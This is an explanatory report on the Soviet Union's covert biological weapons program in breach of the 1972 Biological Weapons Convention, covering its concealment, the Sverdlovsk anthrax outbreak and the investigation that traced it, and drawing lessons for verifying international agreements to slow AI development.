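# Secret violation of weapons agreements by autocracies and lessons for AI restraint

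## The bioweapons ban and the question it raises for AI

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty under which states give up germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972, took effect on March 26, 1975, and was the first treaty to ban the production of an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. By May 2025 it had 189 parties. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it in 1972, but for about two decades afterwards it secretly ran the largest biological weapons program on record.

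That government owned the laboratories and employed the scientists, and no court, newspaper or opposition party could obstruct it. It was as able as any government to make its own people obey a ban. The case now bears on artificial intelligence because an agreement to slow the development of more capable AI would probably have to include China, whose rulers also have wide powers over firms and laboratories. People disagree about whether such powers make a government a better or a more dangerous partner in an agreement.

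### What the treaty forbids

In Article I, the core of the treaty, each party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* includes the article's wording and a history of the negotiations.

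The Biological Weapons Convention has a test of "type/quantity/purpose", as the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov calls it in a 2021 introductory note to the treaty, rather than a list of forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a small culture of anthrax, but a ton of the same strain, dried and milled for spraying, would be illegal. This test lets the ban cover agents nobody has invented yet, but anyone who wants to prove a breach has to show what the material is for.

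This is the difficulty with *dual-use* technology, which serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. For example, the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. Defensive research blurs the line further. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the convention does not ban work on defenses against biological weapons, and a government that wants to defend itself has reason to study how an attack would work. President Richard Nixon still allowed such study when he ended the American weapons program. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records the decision, limits American work to defense but permits research into the "offensive aspects" required to plan defenses.

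Article IV requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its own territory. The treaty therefore depends on *domestic control*, a ruler's power to make the country's firms, agencies and scientists obey orders, including orders to stop. Article XIII lets a state withdraw lawfully on three months' notice if it tells the other parties and the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

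A government that regrets signing an agreement has two options. *Open exit* means publicly announcing that it is leaving, as the United States did in 2018 when it left the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program. A *secret breach* means doing what the agreement forbids while remaining a party to it and denying the act. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, describes how Iran began hidden nuclear work around the end of the 1990s while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and how an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Open exit warns rivals, who can then rearm, while a secret breach lets a government get the weapon and still benefit from everyone else's restraint. Soviet leaders could have lawfully left the bioweapons ban at any time but never did.

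### Why it has no inspections

*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit a nuclear plant to confirm that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Arms control treaties of the late 1960s and early 1970s usually had some form of it. Tuzmukhamedov lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on that agency; a Latin American treaty, which had its own agency; and the Soviet-American treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, which each side could monitor by satellite and radar without entering the other's territory.

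The Biological Weapons Convention had nothing comparable. A party that suspects a violation can consult the other side and then complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. The Soviet Union held a veto there. Only Russia has ever lodged a formal complaint, in 2022, over a debunked story about weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

The omission was deliberate and began with Britain's proposal for a separate biological ban in July 1969. The British delegate, Fred Mulley, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that month that verification in the usual sense "is simply not possible in the field of biological warfare" (quoted in Feakes, *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2023). He argued that agents for hostile use are generally indistinguishable from those that medicine needs, and that a state could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in a building the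 size of a small house or a large garage. The treaty's parties later described it as resting on "national rather than on international means of verification", meaning that each government would check itself.

The United States came to the same position in a different way. Nixon had renounced all biological warfare on November 25, 1969, before any other state had promised anything in return. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) traces the decision partly to public criticism during the Vietnam War and partly to scientific advice. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that the weapons were very risky and had limited military use.

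By the time the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons in March 1971, the United States had little of its own left to trade. That spring, Kissinger explained to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* why the lack of on-site checks was acceptable. Effective inspection would have to be extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", the weapons had "questionable utility", and it suited the United States to bind other countries to a policy it had already adopted alone. All the agencies involved therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

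The lack of a strong check does not make a weak one adequate, so that "hence" is justified only if a Soviet breach would do the United States little harm. The low opinion of the weapons was supposed to guarantee this. The same inference would be much harder to justify for AI. Wasil and colleagues argue that, because AI may have great strategic value, any international agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation.

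The Soviet Union, which would later violate the treaty, also strongly influenced its wording. According to Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Joseph Godber told members that the final text stemmed "directly from a Soviet redraft". The British original had contained an express ban on using the weapons and a complaints procedure that involved the UN Secretary-General. A member asked the government to restore both, but Godber declined because he feared that reopening the wording would endanger the treaty. However, the lost procedure would hardly have exposed a secret factory, since it dealt with the use of biological weapons in war, and the Americans were no keener than the Soviets to admit inspectors.

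Some governments objected at the time. The UN General Assembly commended the convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, but France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls were inadequate. China stayed out of the negotiations and did not sign. In 1972 it called the convention a "sham" and criticized it for not covering chemical weapons.

The parties later tried to add checks. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year. A group of experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiators worked on a binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. Feakes reports that their last working draft contained 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The chair then proposed a compromise that combined declarations of relevant facilities, visits to check the declarations, and investigations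 of suspected breaches. The effort collapsed in 2001, when a democracy, the United States, announced that it could not support the text. According to Wampler, the Bush administration doubted that the measures could verify compliance and worried about its own defensive research and American companies' confidential information.

### Two arguments from the same power

In this report, an *autocracy* is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose rulers face no independent courts, press or legislature. The Soviet Union was one. A *personalist regime* is an autocracy in which one leader dominates decisions and no party or army can check that leader, as in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. The Soviet Union after Stalin was not a personalist regime, since Nikita Khrushchev's party colleagues removed him in 1964.

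An *AI slowdown agreement* is a deal between states to limit or delay the development of more capable AI systems. In a simple version, the United States and China would both promise not to train any system with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Like the bioweapons ban, such a deal would involve dual-use equipment, because a data center can use the same chips for permitted or forbidden work.

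Should other states want an autocracy as a partner in a deal of this kind? Two arguments begin from the same fact, the ruler's domestic control, and arrive at opposite advice. The *argument from control* favors the autocrat:

1. An AI slowdown agreement works only if the companies, agencies and scientists in each country stop doing what it forbids.
2. A ruler with domestic control can make every laboratory stop. No court can suspend the order, no legislature can hold it up, and no election will bring in a successor who campaigned against it.
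3. So when such a ruler promises to stop, the ruler is able to keep the promise.

The bioweapons ban is a mild example of the obstacles a democratic leader faces. Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, and the Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974. The treaty itself met little opposition. The delay came from a dispute over whether another agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, covered herbicides and tear gas.

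The *argument from silence* counts against the autocrat:

1. Outsiders cannot see everything that happens in another country's laboratories, so they depend heavily on people inside who reveal a breach: employees who talk, reporters who publish, legislators who ask questions.
2. A ruler with domestic control can silence all of these people.
3. Such a ruler can therefore expect a secret breach to stay secret, and to cost little.
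4. So other states cannot trust the ruler's promise.

If either argument is right, it ought to be most clearly right about a personalist regime, where no party or army can countermand the leader's order or force a secret into the open. Each argument also depends on an unstated assumption. The argument from control assumes that the ruler wants the laboratories to stop. The argument from silence assumes that the ruler would cheat given the chance, and that satellites, inspectors or spies could not replace insiders in exposing the cheating.

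### Ability, will and visibility

Strictly speaking, the two conclusions are compatible, because a ruler may be able to keep a promise that nobody else has grounds to trust. To keep an agreement, a ruler needs the *ability* to make their own people comply and the *will* to do so. Reassuring the other parties also takes *visibility*, some way for them to tell whether compliance is real. The argument from control is about ability, and the argument from silence is mainly about visibility. A ruler's domestic control does not show whether the ruler wants to comply.

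Even a state that wants to give up a weapon may lack the ability to do so fully, and its violations may stay hidden. In the United States, Nixon decided to give up biological weapons before there was a treaty, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) violated his order by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus. Wampler recounts that the stock came to light in 1975, through hearings of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. The Soviet Union lacked the will to stop, and the treaty gave other states no means of noticing.

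A government can also keep most of its promise and still fail to convince other governments. The United States drew up plans to destroy its whole arsenal, and in January 1976 the head of every federal department and agency certified to the president that their organization was in full compliance with the convention. Moscow had no way to check these certifications. Wampler describes why Soviet officials suspected that the American program had never ended. A retired head of the program, General J. H. Rothschild, had said in 1964 that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an attack on Western Europe. American defensive research left room for the study of offensive uses, and then the CIA's stock became public. Wampler thinks that such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet program. However, the hearings on the CIA's stock cannot have prompted the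 decision to cheat, because they took place in 1975 and Wasil and colleagues date the start of the Soviet Union's main covert program to 1973. The hearings may have made it easier to justify continuing the program.

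## How the Soviet Union built a banned weapons program in secret

The Red Army had started the Soviet biological weapons program in 1928, long before the treaty, but by the late 1960s the program was doing badly. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology had also not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and whose views Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on scientists until 1964. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later helped run the program, told Zilinskas that the high command had considered closing it, so the Soviet program could have ended at about the same time as the American one, and for much the same reason.

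### A biochemist in need of money

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a Moscow biochemist, joined the Communist Party in 1962, at 28, and rose quickly. By the early 1970s he was a full member of the Academy of Sciences and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small party committee that ruled the country. He had many contacts in the West and could see that genetic engineering was about to leave Soviet biology even further behind. Catching up would take a lot of money. A former weapons scientist later quoted him as saying that the party leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas concedes that the line may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg interviewed said it was Ovchinnikov who had won the leadership over.

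In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee that national defense required weapons based on the new biology. The memorandum has never become public. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected to Britain, described it to Western officials, but he knew its contents only from friends in the Academy. Leitenberg names four scientists as the memorandum's authors in slides published by CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland. He calls their motive "parochial" because they were competing for research funds, which seems to be part of the reason the largest biological weapons program on record began.

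Ovchinnikov also needed a general's support. Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor, had directed the military's biological work since the 1950s and believed in the weapons. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued against the officers who wanted to close the program by using Ovchinnikov's warnings about what the Pentagon might do with genetic engineering.

Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defense, but Ovchinnikov had impressed him. When Soviet officials learned that the leader favored something, they would say "there is an opinion" and carry it out without asking questions. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff made the real decision and that the Politburo let it do so. The documents are still secret, so nobody without access to them can say how closely Brezhnev and his colleagues looked at what they were approving.

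### From decree to front organization

In testimony to the U.S. Congress, Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, put the Central Committee's approval "precisely at the end of 1971". The Soviet Union signed the ban a few months later, in April 1972. So this was not a government that promised in good faith and later changed its mind: it had decided to expand the program before it made the promise. The organization took longer to build. Zilinskas and Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describe most of the steps:

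- In 1971 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a secret joint decree that gave military biotechnology high priority.
- In 1972 the Council of Ministers created a secret body to advise on the work and supervise it. It had a harmless name, the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics, and a place under the Academy of Sciences.
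- In 1973 the Ministry of Defense replaced Smirnov's old office with a new one, the 15th Directorate, and put him in charge of it. In the same year a second joint decree ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization for making drugs and vaccines.
- On April 24, 1974, the government agency that ran the civilian microbiological industry formally founded Biopreparat. It transferred several existing factories to the new organization that June.

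Some histories therefore date Biopreparat to 1973, when the leadership ordered it, and others to 1974, when its civilian parent set it up. Zilinskas traces the order to the 1971 decree. Wasil and colleagues date the start of the covert program to 1973, which is when it was organized, about two years after the decision.

Also in 1974, the government issued an open decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The country had real civilian uses for the new biology, and the decree gave all the new institutes and factories a public reason to exist.

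### Who gave the orders and who paid

One member of the Politburo was responsible for the whole defense industry. According to Smithson, the party's general secretaries received briefings on biological weapons and authorized the main directives, in papers that called the program only "special problems". Below them, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons, followed the program from the construction of laboratories to the finished product.

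Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defense's 15th Directorate funded it, supplied most of its staff, supervised its work and coordinated that work with the army's own institutes. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock, the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences lent institutes, and the Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment. The Ministry of Justice kept special courts, judges and lawyers for any legal matter involving the program's people or buildings.

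Very few people could see the whole program. According to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, the 15th Directorate, the Military Industrial Commission and two or three members of the Central Committee's staff set policy, and there was no legislative committee to question them. The program was even more secret than nuclear weapons, which Zilinskas attributes to its illegality. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about military strategy, but the two resulting volumes do not contain the words "biology" or "biological".

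### A cover story that was partly true

Many of Biopreparat's plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad. According to Leitenberg's slides, about 15 percent of the work at its institutes was civilian and served as cover. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021), which draws on Russian archival documents, describes how the state concealed the organization, with its five dual-use production plants, inside the civilian microbiological industry.

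It was hard even in principle to prove that some factories violated the treaty. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants the government held in reserve. Within a year of an order to prepare for a major war, they could together have started to make biological agents by the thousands of tons. Until then, they could make ordinary products. Under the treaty's test of type, quantity and purpose, an inspector looking at an idle production line would have no quantity to measure and would have to guess the line's purpose.

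The government had prepared false explanations, which insiders called "legends", for anyone who got close enough to ask questions. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how they worked. The offensive program against human beings was code-named Ferment. A separate program, Problem 5, existed to defend the country against biological attack and dangerous natural diseases, and the public health service's anti-plague institutes ran much of it. If a regional official became curious about a Biopreparat institute, its managers would say the work was defensive and therefore secret.

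This lie was plausible because the treaty allows defensive research and the defensive program was real. Its scientists, except possibly some institute directors, had not heard of Ferment, so they could have honestly denied any offensive work.

### What the scientists knew

The program also hid its purpose from most of its own staff by *compartmentation*, which means dividing secret work so that each person knows only a part of it. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of clearance:

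1. New recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a microbe causes disease. Their superiors told them not to discuss their work with the laboratory next door, which struck them as odd.
2. At the second level, scientists learned that they had joined a secret weapons program. Officials assured them that it would use their research only to defend the country against an aggressive American program.
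3. At the third level, they learned that the work was offensive, and they received an overview of some of the weapons under development.
4. At the fourth level, they received details of particular weapons projects and some of the connections between them.

Staff signed a promise of secrecy at every level of awareness. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing the second-level briefing. Leitenberg's slides list only three levels (civilian, defensive and offensive), which is consistent with Smithson's account because Smithson divides the people who knew the truth into two groups. Few people knew it. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance for offensive work.

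It is harder to say how many of the others were fooled. Domaradskij remarked that only someone barely off mother's milk could have failed to understand what the work was for. Scientists at the army's institutes knew about the treaty, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists have said that nobody told them about the treaty. This claim is convenient for them, but it is not absurd, because *Pravda*, the party newspaper, left out Article I, which contains the ban, when it announced that the treaty had taken effect.

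### Closed cities, the KGB and the censors

A scientist who did understand could do little about it. Many of the institutes were in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps, and their mail went to numbered post office boxes. Two departments of the KGB, the state security service, operated in each institute and controlled its documents and all its communications. Only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. The state also paid scientists well and gave them access to special shops and holiday resorts, so they had something to lose. Smithson calls them economically privileged but "psychologically jailed". Many privately objected to the work but felt they could not resign without extreme consequences.

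Outside the institutes, state censors reviewed all print, radio and television before publication, and some of them worked inside the Ministry of Defense, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. The parliament approved whatever the party sent it. A weapons scientist troubled by the work therefore could not turn to the press or the parliament, and no senior insider defected until Pasechnik did in 1989. The leadership kept tens of thousands of people quiet for well over a decade, which strongly supports the second premise of the argument from silence.

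### How firm the numbers are

Smithson estimates that the whole program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in 40 to 50 facilities. By her count, roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, which leaves about 10,000 in the rest of the program. Rimmington estimates that Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000.

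The staff figures are rough estimates. Smithson's are based partly on the memoir of Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who left for the United States in 1992. Most of the people counted did not know how many people the program employed. The count also depends on who is considered a weapons worker. Someone who packed antibiotics at a Biopreparat factory worked for a weapons organization, but whether that person worked on weapons depends on what the factory was for.

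The count of sites has the same weakness. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 under civilian cover. The institutes that Smithson lists under each ministry add up to about 75, well above her own total, presumably because many of them did only occasional work for the program. It is safe to conclude that the program employed tens of thousands of people at several dozen sites. A more exact figure would require the Ministry of Defense's records, which are closed.

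According to Leitenberg, by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. But the weapons in its stockpile that year still contained traditional strains, with none of the genetic engineering that Ovchinnikov had promised.

### Alibek and the historians

Much of what the public knows about Biopreparat comes from Alibek, who managed one of its largest production plants and then became its deputy director. No one of comparable rank has described the organization at such length. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that he spent seventeen years inside it and that American officials got their first comprehensive picture of it from him.

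The main scholarly account is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012). CISSM lists the book's sources as interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas confirm Alibek's central claim that the Soviet Union ran a huge offensive program behind a civilian front, in breach of the treaty, but they disagree with him on several dramatic points.

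Alibek suggests, for instance, that the Red Army deliberately spread disease among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Leitenberg calls the allegation "spurious" in his slides. A more important question for the Cold War is whether the Soviet Union could have attacked American cities with biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg told Congress that he had found no evidence that it had such a warhead. He adds in his slides that the subject did not come up in Alibek's original debriefings and that American intelligence did not believe the weapon existed. Soviet designers began work on one in the 1970s but never finished it. The bombers meant to carry the biological weapons could reach Europe and China, but no part of the United States except Alaska.

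Smithson counts Alibek among the few people with access to information about the entire program, but Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. I think Zilinskas has the stronger argument because the organization divided its secrets so carefully, and the missing missile supports his view.

He is a strong witness on what happened inside Biopreparat from the mid-1970s, but a weaker one on the Ministry of Defense, the Politburo and anything before he arrived, including the 1971 decision.

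The historians' evidence is limited in a similar way. They mostly interviewed people from Biopreparat, and no one from the military side has spoken truthfully about it. Their book is more reliable than the memoir only where they could compare several witnesses with one another and with the surviving papers.

### Why the leadership did it

Smithson reports that Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, considered biological weapons a surprise advantage at a small fraction of the cost of other arms. The treaty made the surprise more valuable, since other countries were giving the weapons up. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the secret among the six factors behind the decision. But he points out that a government cannot deter anyone with a weapon it denies having. A secret arsenal is therefore useful only if the government might actually use it.

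Détente, the easing of relations with the West in the early 1970s, did not stop the program. In an American account that Zilinskas quotes, Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get credits and technology, while large military programs continued.

The other motive was the belief that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB had made this claim in briefings to every scientist from a secret laboratory whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed, but it never showed Biopreparat's scientists any evidence. When a delegation under the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, the minister complained that the visit was superficial.

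American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons, and after Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they had a double agent report that a secret offensive program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year, a few months before the Soviet decision.

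Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the double-agent deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program, as the Bangor Daily News reported in *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that in his judgment the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, because none of his informants had heard of it and the Central Committee papers do not mention it. The second reason is weak, because those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and could easily omit a double agent's reports from 1970.

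Whatever the double agent achieved, laboratory scientists probably believed more sincerely than senior officials that the United States still had a program. Zilinskas argues that the heads of the intelligence services saw the raw reports and must have known that the United States had quit. Military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Lower-ranking officers and scientists could not check what they were told.

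Neither motive explains what the weapons were for. Leitenberg has found no plan for their use, and in his slides he raises the possibility of an "acquisition program run amok", in which the ministries kept building because nobody was responsible for asking why. The Ministry of Defense was not enthusiastic about the decision to expand. Ambitious scientists and one committed general proposed the breach, and a leader who avoided the subject let it happen. This fits badly with the picture of a ruler who calculates the gains from cheating and then orders it.

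### What Gorbachev approved

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, negotiated deep cuts in nuclear and conventional arms, but his role in the biological program is the most disputed point in its history. Smithson writes that in the winter of 1987 he signed a billion-dollar five-year plan to develop new agents and build two more production facilities. She cites Alibek's memoir and a 1999 work by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker. Zilinskas wrote in a 2006 article that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 that gradually scaled the program back, after which Biopreparat's funding declined.

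The Politburo papers lie somewhere between these accounts. Leitenberg reports that discussion of the "special problems" began in November 1986, when Soviet leaders expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country. They proposed to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. To people inside Biopreparat, this policy could have looked like expansion, since a state that gives up its stockpile needs more capacity to make a new one quickly. This is a guess about how the accounts fit together. No published document confirms the billion-dollar plan, and Alibek was in a better position to know that the money had arrived than to know who had approved it.

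The evidence that Gorbachev knew about the program is much better, although historians disagree about when he learned of it. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear before May 15, 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defense industry, sent him a letter about the program. Leitenberg goes further, saying the papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program while he was denying it to Western leaders. This is hard to dispute for the months after the letter, but the evidence for earlier years is circumstantial, namely that he led the Politburo while it was discussing what to do with the stockpiles.

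Zaikov's letter was unreliable. Hoffman calls it a "very selective" account and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. Zaikov also assured Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same.

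## How the Soviet program was discovered and what exposure changed

In 1969, when Nixon was deciding whether to give up biological weapons, the CIA believed the Soviet military was skeptical of them. According to Smithson, the agency reasoned that the weapons acted slowly and unpredictably and that the Soviet population was also vulnerable to them. It thought the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, but that "political considerations would weigh very heavily against" using the weapons first.

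Smithson calls this judgment very wrong. It was a fair description of the Soviet high command in 1969, but the 1971 decision made it outdated, and no senior insider told the West about the change until 1989. Satellites helped little because a biological weapons plant has few features visible from outside.

### The Sverdlovsk epidemic

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Most of them lived or worked in the city's southernmost district, which contained a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. They had fever, coughs and trouble breathing, and died an average of three days after falling ill.

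Doctors confirmed anthrax on April 11. Health workers then disinfected patients' homes and gave antibiotics to their families, while police shot stray dogs and fire brigades washed buildings and trees. About 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible for vaccination received at least one dose. The city buried the dead in one section of a cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime.

The authorities blamed bad meat. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned it. In 1980, Soviet medical and veterinary journals published the same explanation, that people had eaten or handled animals that had died of anthrax.

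Like Biopreparat's cover, this story was partly true. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that April.

### The American assessment of 1980

The Western press first reported the epidemic in early 1980. In March, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation.

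That month the US Defense Intelligence Agency completed an assessment based on four Soviet informants. The most important, in Smithson's view, was a physician who had spoken to other doctors whose patients had symptoms that did not fit anthrax from food or from a cut in the skin, which left inhalation as the remaining route of infection. The informants also described a loud bang at the military complex and the deaths of seven or eight reservists who had been inside it. They said that about ten days later a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was to blame.

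The agency was right that the victims had inhaled spores from the military site, but later research contradicts some of the details. Five reservists died, not seven or eight. According to the assessment, they died within days of the accident, but the first death came more than a week later, on April 11. The main treatment center was a city hospital, not the vacated military hospital the informants had described. Secondhand reports of this quality could justify an accusation but could not prove it.

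### Why some scientists believed the meat story

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose studies had reached Kissinger in 1969, had reason to distrust American accusations. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying toxins called "yellow rain". Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings.

Meselson wanted to examine the Sverdlovsk case for himself. In *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), he describes asking the head of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring together scientists from rival countries, to renew an earlier request to Soviet officials. The officials invited him to Moscow to talk to four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak.

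Two of the physicians toured the United States in 1988 and reported 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin infections, 96 in all, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Meselson and three colleagues who attended the meetings thought the visitors had made a plausible case, but they wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the city itself. That September, Meselson wrote about the controversy in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The same issue called for an objective review of the American charges and for both countries to open their declared defense laboratories to each other's scientists.

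The scientists had good reason to find the account credible. The speakers were doctors who had worked on the outbreak, the livestock deaths were real, and the death toll was nearly correct. The account was false about how the victims had caught the disease, which nobody could check from Massachusetts. The length of the epidemic also seemed to support the meat story. New cases appeared for almost six weeks, whereas the limited human data suggested that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within two to six days.

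### How the wind records settled the question

Russians publicly challenged the official story before foreigners could disprove it. Doctors in Sverdlovsk began questioning it in the Russian press in 1990. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Meselson's team reached the city the following month.

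The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used other sources, including a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, gravestones, household interviews, and notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They then worked out the source in four steps:

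1. **Place.** They mapped where 66 patients, some of them survivors, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip.
2. **Date.** Five of the dead had lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime reservist classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2, so these men could not have caught the disease there any earlier. The first patients fell ill on April 4.
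3. **Wind.** Records from the city's airport showed that in this short window the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, from about 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month.
4. **Animals.** Six villages where livestock had died lay along the same line, the farthest of them 50 kilometers from Compound 19. The first confirmed animal deaths came on April 5.

Contaminated meat would have followed the routes of shops and traders, and could have killed people and sheep along the path of one day's wind only by an extraordinary coincidence. The long epidemic was also consistent with a single release, because spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. In experiments, monkeys fell ill up to about 90 days after exposure.

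The head of a Russian disarmament committee objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people even as it thins out. In their model, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometers from the source, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell by only a factor of 4. They could not explain, however, why no patient was younger than 24.

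The autopsies supported the same conclusion. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the victims' tissues indicated inhalation. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson calling the 1994 findings "definitive proof". Years later, scientists sequenced the strain's genome from preserved autopsy tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering (Medical Xpress, 2016).

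### How much anthrax escaped

In a 1994 paper, Meselson and colleagues estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. Smithson puts the amount at about 100 grams of dried anthrax and says it escaped because nobody replaced a ventilation filter. She cites Alibek's memoir and the 1994 paper, although the paper's highest estimate is less than a hundredth of her figure.

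The paper's estimate of the size of the release is based on illness at a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometers downwind. About 450 people worked in the factory's pipe shop, and 10 of them, roughly 2 percent, became ill. The estimate is the size of release needed for a person there to inhale enough spores to have a 2 percent chance of dying.

The estimated size of the release depends on how infectious the spores were. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half the people who inhale it, and susceptibility varies widely, a dose of nine spores kills 2 percent. The model then gives a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. If the dose that kills half is 45,000 spores, and everyone is equally susceptible, the estimate is 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

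Under the same model, a pipe-shop worker would have inhaled about one of every 440 million spores released. The larger figure, a hundred grams of pure spores, is roughly 100 trillion spores, so each worker would have inhaled more than 200,000. Even assuming the spores were less infectious, that dose would have killed nearly everyone in the building.

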